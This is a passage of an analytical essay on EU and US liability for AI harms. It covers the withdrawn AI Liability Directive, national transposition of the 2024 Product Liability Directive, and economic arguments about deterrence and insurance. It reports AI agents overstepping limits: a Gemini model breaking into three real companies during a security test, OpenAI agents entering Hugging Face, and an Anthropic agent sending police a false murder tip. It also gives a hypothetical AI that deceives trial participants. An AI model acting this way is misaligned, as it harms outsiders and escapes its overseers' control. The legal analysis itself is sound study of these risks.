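Supporters and opponents of the withdrawal both warned of fragmented rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the proposal would have produced different rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Axel Voss, the centre-right German MEP who led Parliament's work on the proposal, said the withdrawal would leave AI liability to 27 national legal systems. He called this a "Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech" in a statement quoted in SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025*.

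Virkkunen had a point, because the proposal left fault and damage to national law and let states keep rules more favourable to claimants. But withdrawing it does not make the 27 national systems more alike. The Commission had warned in 2022 that without an EU law, states would adopt their own rules for AI, and it named five countries whose AI strategies mentioned liability.

The Commission had also estimated that the proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, mainly through greater legal certainty. This looks optimistic because, as a Verfassungsblog article points out, companies would still have needed experts on each country's liability law. The article concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, which seems right, since the proposal mainly offered victims help with proof.

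Andrea Bertolini made a more radical criticism in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for Parliament published on 24 July, eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal. Bertolini recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The recruitment applicant would then not need to prove fault or work out which of several companies had caused the problem. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that Bertolini expected the withdrawal to fragment the law but considered the original proposal worse than no legislation.

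Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in 2020. The Commission chose a milder approach after most businesses in its consultation called strict liability disproportionate. It planned to reconsider strict liability five years after the new rules took effect, but the withdrawal of the directive cancelled that review.

### The attempt to revive it

In 2026, members of Parliament called for the proposal's return in a written question to the Commission. The full Parliament took up the dispute on 22 October, in a debate on global AI rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. She argued that if a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it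 innovative, and the manufacturer has to pay.

That comparison works better as an argument for the 2024 Directive, which already applies the same liability rules to AI that injures someone as to a phone charger that does. It has little relevance to the recruitment applicant, whose harm the Directive does not cover.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and that European developers are falling behind. Her group is not united on this. Voss, who also belongs to it, had asked for an updated proposal in 2025, and in the debate he called for an international inspection system with liability requirements.

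Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal. He blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments are represented, and said that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had countered the point about the Act in an interview a few days earlier, saying that its fines can punish a company but do not compensate its victims.

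Only the Commission can formally propose a new EU law, and governments would have to agree to it, so the plan has little chance unless both change their position.

### When an AI agent breaks into a company

Van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing because of several incidents in 2026. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported similar incidents.

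Suppose the same thing happens in 2027 to a software firm in Lyon. An AI agent meant to attack a simulated network gets into the firm's servers and deletes customer records. The firm spends €300,000 on experts and repairs, none of which it can recover under the 2024 Directive, because only human beings can claim. A self-employed programmer would fail too, because the deleted data were used for work and the costs are pure economic loss.

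If the developer had not yet released the model, it could also argue that it had neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service, since a test on American servers is hardly a first commercial use in the EU. If the model was already on sale in Europe, this defence would probably fail, but the firm still could not claim compensation.

One of the firm's customers might have a stronger claim. If the agent destroyed her private family photographs and the model was a defective product on the EU market, she could claim for the lost data, but not if the agent only copied the photographs.

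The firm can still bring a fault-based claim. EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, which here is France. The firm would have to prove that the developer was careless, for example by letting the agent reach the internet without adequate safeguards.

The withdrawn proposal would have applied to such a claim, but it might not have helped much. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model is not automatically one. Its presumption would have applied only if the firm found it excessively difficult to prove that the developer's carelessness led to the agent's actions. Proving this may be fairly easy if the developer publishes a detailed account of its mistake, as a responsible developer should. The incidents are therefore a better argument for a broader law, such as Hacker's version with general-purpose AI included, than for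 reviving the 2022 text.

In an interview with Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says several members of Parliament worry that people and European businesses are not fully protected when AI companies run risky experiments. The Commission is looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, an inquiry that Euronews describes as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Even if the inquiry led to a fine, the firm in Lyon would get none of the money.

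### Which countries have passed their laws

For people the 2024 Directive does cover, much depends on whether their country puts it into national law by 9 December 2026. Hungary did so first, in December 2025, followed by Lithuania on 25 June 2026 and Croatia on 7 July. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states, still listed only these three in late summer. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

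Germany has since joined the first group. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed its law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria is late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and consultation ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill.

### What a claimant can do where the law is late

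Suppose Marta, the user of the triage app, lives in Austria, and Austria has still not passed a law implementing the Directive when the app fails in April 2027. She cannot rely on the Directive itself against the company, because the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties. She has several other options, but none is as good as a law passed on time.

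An injured person in Austria can sue under the country's existing product liability law, which stays in force until parliament replaces it. Since *Marleasing* (1990), national courts have had to interpret national law in line with directives as far as possible. This duty applies to the 2024 Directive once the deadline for transposing it has passed. A judge might well read an old definition of "product" as covering software, but would find it much harder to read a new presumption of defect into a law that places the burden of proof on the claimant, because courts need not interpret a law against its clear meaning.

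If she loses for that reason, she can sue the Austrian state. Under *Francovich* (1991), a state must compensate people for losses caused by its failure to implement a directive that was meant to give them rights. In *Dillenkofer* (1996), the Court added that taking no measures by the deadline is in itself a serious enough breach. However, Marta would have to show in this second lawsuit that she would have won the first under the Directive, and few injured people can afford a second lawsuit.

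If the company were a public body, such as a state hospital that developed its own app, she could rely directly on the Directive's clear and unconditional parts. But she could not benefit from the German law simply by suing in Germany, because EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was marketed there.

Parliament might still save her claim. The Austrian draft covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If parliament passed it late without changing that date, the law might apply to her app, which came out in January. Companies therefore can't safely assume that a delay would protect them from liability.

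### Where national laws differ

The Directive is meant to give people the same protection everywhere, but the national drafts already differ on points that matter for AI.

The first is the presumption for claimants who face "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or its effects. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording in their drafts, which could let more claimants benefit. The Directive does not expressly allow states to lower this threshold, so a company that loses a case there may ask the national court to refer the question to the Court of Justice. A claimant should therefore prepare to meet the Directive's own test as well.

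Disclosure rules vary too. An Inside Privacy overview updated in June 2026 explains that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order a company to create new documents by compiling existing information. Finland's draft lets courts decide only how a company presents evidence that already exists, and rules out fines or bailiffs to enforce such orders. Marta could ask for a table of missed emergencies before and after the app's update in Denmark, but in Finland she might get only the raw records and have to pay an expert to make the table.

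Finland plans to continue excluding the development risk defence, as Article 18 allows, which is more generous to claimants. Germany keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products, and most of the other published drafts also keep it. If an AI model injures someone by failing in a way no known test would have revealed, that person could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

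## Whether liability makes AI developers safer

Product liability compensates injured people and may also prevent injuries, because a company that must pay for harm has a reason to cause less of it. How well this works for AI depends mainly on how much of the harm a developer would have to pay for in practice.

### Why paying for harm should lead to care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard economic model. A company spends *x* on care, and spending more lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause harm *L*. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, or *x + p(x)L*. This total is lowest when the last euro spent on care reduces expected harm by one euro.

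Under strict liability, the company pays *L* whenever the accident happens. Its own expected costs are therefore also *x + p(x)L*, so its cheapest choice is the best one for society, and no regulator has to tell it which precautions to take.

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing €10 billion of harm, and a €10 million precaution would cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm would fall from €200 million to €100 million, so a company that has to pay for all the harm will take the precaution, because it saves ten times what it costs.

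Now suppose the company has only €500 million to lose. It goes bankrupt whether the harm is €500 million or €10 billion, so spending €10 million on the precaution cuts its expected loss by only €5 million, from €10 million to €5 million. The precaution pays for itself only if the company has at least €1 billion at stake. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay what it owes "judgment-proof".

Shavell shows that this problem is smaller under fault-based liability. If courts require the €10 million precaution, a company that takes it owes nothing, even if the accident happens. The precaution therefore removes the whole 2% risk of bankruptcy instead of halving it, and becomes worthwhile once the company has €500 million to lose.

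The 2024 Directive falls between these two models because liability under it requires a defect but not fault. If the precaution decides whether a court finds the system defective, the company has the stronger incentive of fault-based liability. But it has little reason to take further precautions, since it owes no compensation under the Directive when a system injures people without being defective.

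The largest AI developers can afford ordinary injury claims, so their limited assets matter mainly in a catastrophe. Smaller companies can run out of money much sooner. Character.AI, a chatbot company that families have sued over suicides, has filed for bankruptcy, according to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Article 8 of the 2024 Directive lets member states compensate victims of insolvent companies through special schemes, preferably without public money. Such a scheme makes companies more careful only if riskier companies pay more into it.

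### Weil's case for lawsuits

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks liability can deter even catastrophes. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) notes that developers do not bear most of the risks they create. Governments could tax these risks if they could measure them, as they can with carbon emissions, but nobody can measure how much danger a particular decision at an AI company adds. Weil expects that victims will often be able to trace harm to a particular system once it occurs, which would make lawsuits the better tool.

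He prefers strict liability because fault-based liability only requires companies to follow established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so he wants companies to gain from discovering new methods.

No court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. Weil would therefore make companies pay earlier, through punitive damages on top of compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened.

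In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

The example leaves out that the developer pays the $2 billion only if the smaller accident happens. If the chance of that were one in ten, the developer could expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion, which could itself bankrupt the company.

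Weil acknowledges other problems. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are many times the compensation, and in his example the ratio is 200 to 1. A jury would also have to estimate the risk of something that never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, and without the information an accident provides.

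The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. In a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer article, Weil accepts that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent large ones. He would base the size of the award on how closely the two risks are linked, but nobody knows how to measure that either.

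Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer had enough capital to cover the risk itself. This would make more money available to pay claims and involve an outside insurer with a reason to be cautious.

Developers are unlikely to buy that much insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but tends to weaken the incentive for care if they cannot. Weil's plan therefore needs insurers who can tell a safe AI model from a dangerous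 one.

### The case for rules in advance

Weil was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024). By his account, they saw liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived, doubted it could deal with very large harms, and worried that strict liability would slow innovation.

One of the three, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, was still fairly optimistic about lawsuits in September 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature. He has since changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are now emerging. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he still defends fault-based liability as the best form for AI developers, but says regulation in advance is urgently needed.

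One of his examples shows how far limited assets can distort a company's choices. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns, calculated from his figures, show each programme's cost plus the expected harm, and its cost plus the developer's expected loss under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of harm | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
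|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society is best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that fault-based liability would give it a significant incentive to adopt the better programmes, but his numbers only partly support this. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, because $50 million is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to lose. If courts required the comprehensive programme, a developer that cared only about money would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Neither kind of liability leads to the best result here,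 which supports his broader case for regulation.

His most worrying argument is that liability discourages companies from investigating their own products, because a test that reveals a danger also creates evidence for a future claimant. This matters more for AI than for most products, because society depends heavily on AI companies to find out how dangerous their systems are. Liability may also favour the riskier way to release a model, which is to publish it for anyone to download. If an attacker uses a downloaded model, the victims of the cyberattack may never be able to prove which one it was, whereas a hosted model can leave logs.

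A company that already faces a ruinous claim may become more reckless, since it has little left to lose and a risky new product might save it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause, and personal liability for directors in some cases. But he doubts these changes would be enough, and wants independent experts or officials to check safety work before anyone gets hurt.

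Weil objects that regulators don't know how to make advanced AI safe either, and are worse placed than the companies to find out. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of precautions, but a weaker one against requiring companies to investigate risks and let outsiders check the results. For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan has the stronger case, because Weil's solution needs new laws, early warnings that may never come, and insurers able to judge the risk.

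### How the Directive measures up

Several parts of the 2024 Directive give AI developers a stronger incentive to take care. Liability has no cap, and it covers missing safety updates, so the incentive continues after release.

Article 13, which covers harm partly caused by a third party, matters most for security. If a hacker takes over a care robot through a security hole that makes it defective, the developer owes the injured owner full compensation. The developer may have a claim against the hacker, but the hacker is probably anonymous or unable to pay. The developer should therefore count compensation for such injuries as its own cost when deciding how much to spend on security.

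The same rule could apply when a criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack. The victim would have to show that a lack of safeguards made the model defective and helped to cause her injury. If she succeeded, the criminal's role would not reduce the developer's liability to her. The developer could ask for a reduction only if she, or someone for whom she is responsible, was also at fault.

However, the Directive excludes companies' losses and pure economic loss, which weakens the incentive in the same way as limited assets. Suppose the developer in the €10 billion accident example could pay for all the harm, but 80% of it falls outside the Directive and half of the rest never leads to a successful claim. The developer would then expect to pay €1 billion if the accident happened. The €10 million precaution would save the developer only as much as it costs, even though it would save society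 €100 million. Claims under other laws would narrow the gap, but claimants would usually have to prove fault.

In countries that keep it, the development risk defence weakens Weil's argument that strict liability rewards new safety research. A developer that is not liable for undiscoverable defects gains less from inventing a way to discover them. It might hesitate to publish a new test, because courts could then expect every developer, including the inventor, to know about it.

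A developer that expects to have to disclose its safety records in court has a reason to behave well, but also a reason to keep fewer records. The Directive's presumption against companies that withhold evidence does not cover tests they never ran. The AI Act's documentation duties should help with this once they apply, which is one reason the Directive works better alongside regulation than in place of it.

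The Directive provides for compensation but includes neither of Weil's main remedies for catastrophic risk, which are punitive damages and mandatory insurance for developers. It gives developers a good reason to prevent injuries they can afford to pay for, but a much weaker one to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt them.

### Does liability slow innovation?

The best-known evidence on innovation comes from other industries. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared companies' expected liability costs with their spending on research and development. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more innovation, probably because companies invested in safer designs. At very high levels, they were associated with less. For the average company, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15%.

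Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the effects of a sudden increase in liability risk. Around 1990, a small American maker of jaw implants went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a tiny amount of material for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers withdrew from the market for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents then fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own innovation did not fall significantly.

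This second study is more informative about AI, because a model developer is in a similar position to DuPont. The developer may earn a few hundred euros from a start-up that builds its model into a medical app, yet have to pay millions if a defect in the model injures a patient. Since liability is joint and several, victims will pursue the developer if the start-up has no money. The developer could respond by making the model safer, but it could also refuse medical customers. Kahn warns that strict liability might push AI companies to take over their customers' business themselves and could hold back open-source AI.

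The comparison is limited because DuPont's material was a general-purpose product that doctors and implant makers had put to a risky use, while an AI developer can often improve its model or monitor how customers use it. Neither study covers software, and patents measure inventions without showing how much they help patients.

Weil argues that strict liability discourages only products whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments should subsidise useful AI directly if its makers cannot capture all the benefits. Ramakrishnan is less sure, because an open model that is good at finding security holes may help some criminals but help far more people defend themselves. Its developer would pay for the harm from attacks but earn nothing from most of the attacks the model prevented. The Directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software reduces this problem for only some developers.

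### What insurers have done

Many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks, although Weil wants them to police AI safety. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain policies. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The think tank argues that insurers are now regulating AI by withdrawing from it, when they could be setting safety standards.

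Start-ups including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are competing to price AI risk or offer dedicated AI insurance, according to a post published by the Institute for Law & AI. The post's author works for AIUC, so has an interest in the market's success.

People disagree about what to learn from cyber insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, standard practice in the 2010s. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical about using insurance to make AI safe. Shavell's condition helps explain the disagreement. An insurer can easily check whether a customer uses multi-factor authentication, but checking whether a new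 AI model will behave safely is much harder.

AI companies may be better than outsiders at judging each other. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the leading developers, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each member would have money at stake if another was careless. However, the members build similar systems, so the same flaw could produce claims against several of them at once and exhaust the insurer's funds.

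### The American turn to liability

In autumn 2026, the Trump administration began to promote liability as an alternative to new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. On 9 October, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage. Anthropic had just revealed that, months earlier, one of its agents had sent the police a false tip about a murder.

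American law may not support this approach. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful its developer must be. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

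Members of Congress have proposed two ways to close the gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which resembles fault-based liability. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), the bill also covers companies that operate agents and includes criminal penalties.

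The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, is closer to strict liability, because developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This matters for AI agents, which can harm people who have never used them. The 2024 Directive also protects bystanders, but not companies.

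Hawley disagrees with the White House about whether liability is enough. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he called for new AI regulation as well as liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The EU already combines regulation and liability, since developers must follow the AI Act and can face claims under the 2024 Directive.
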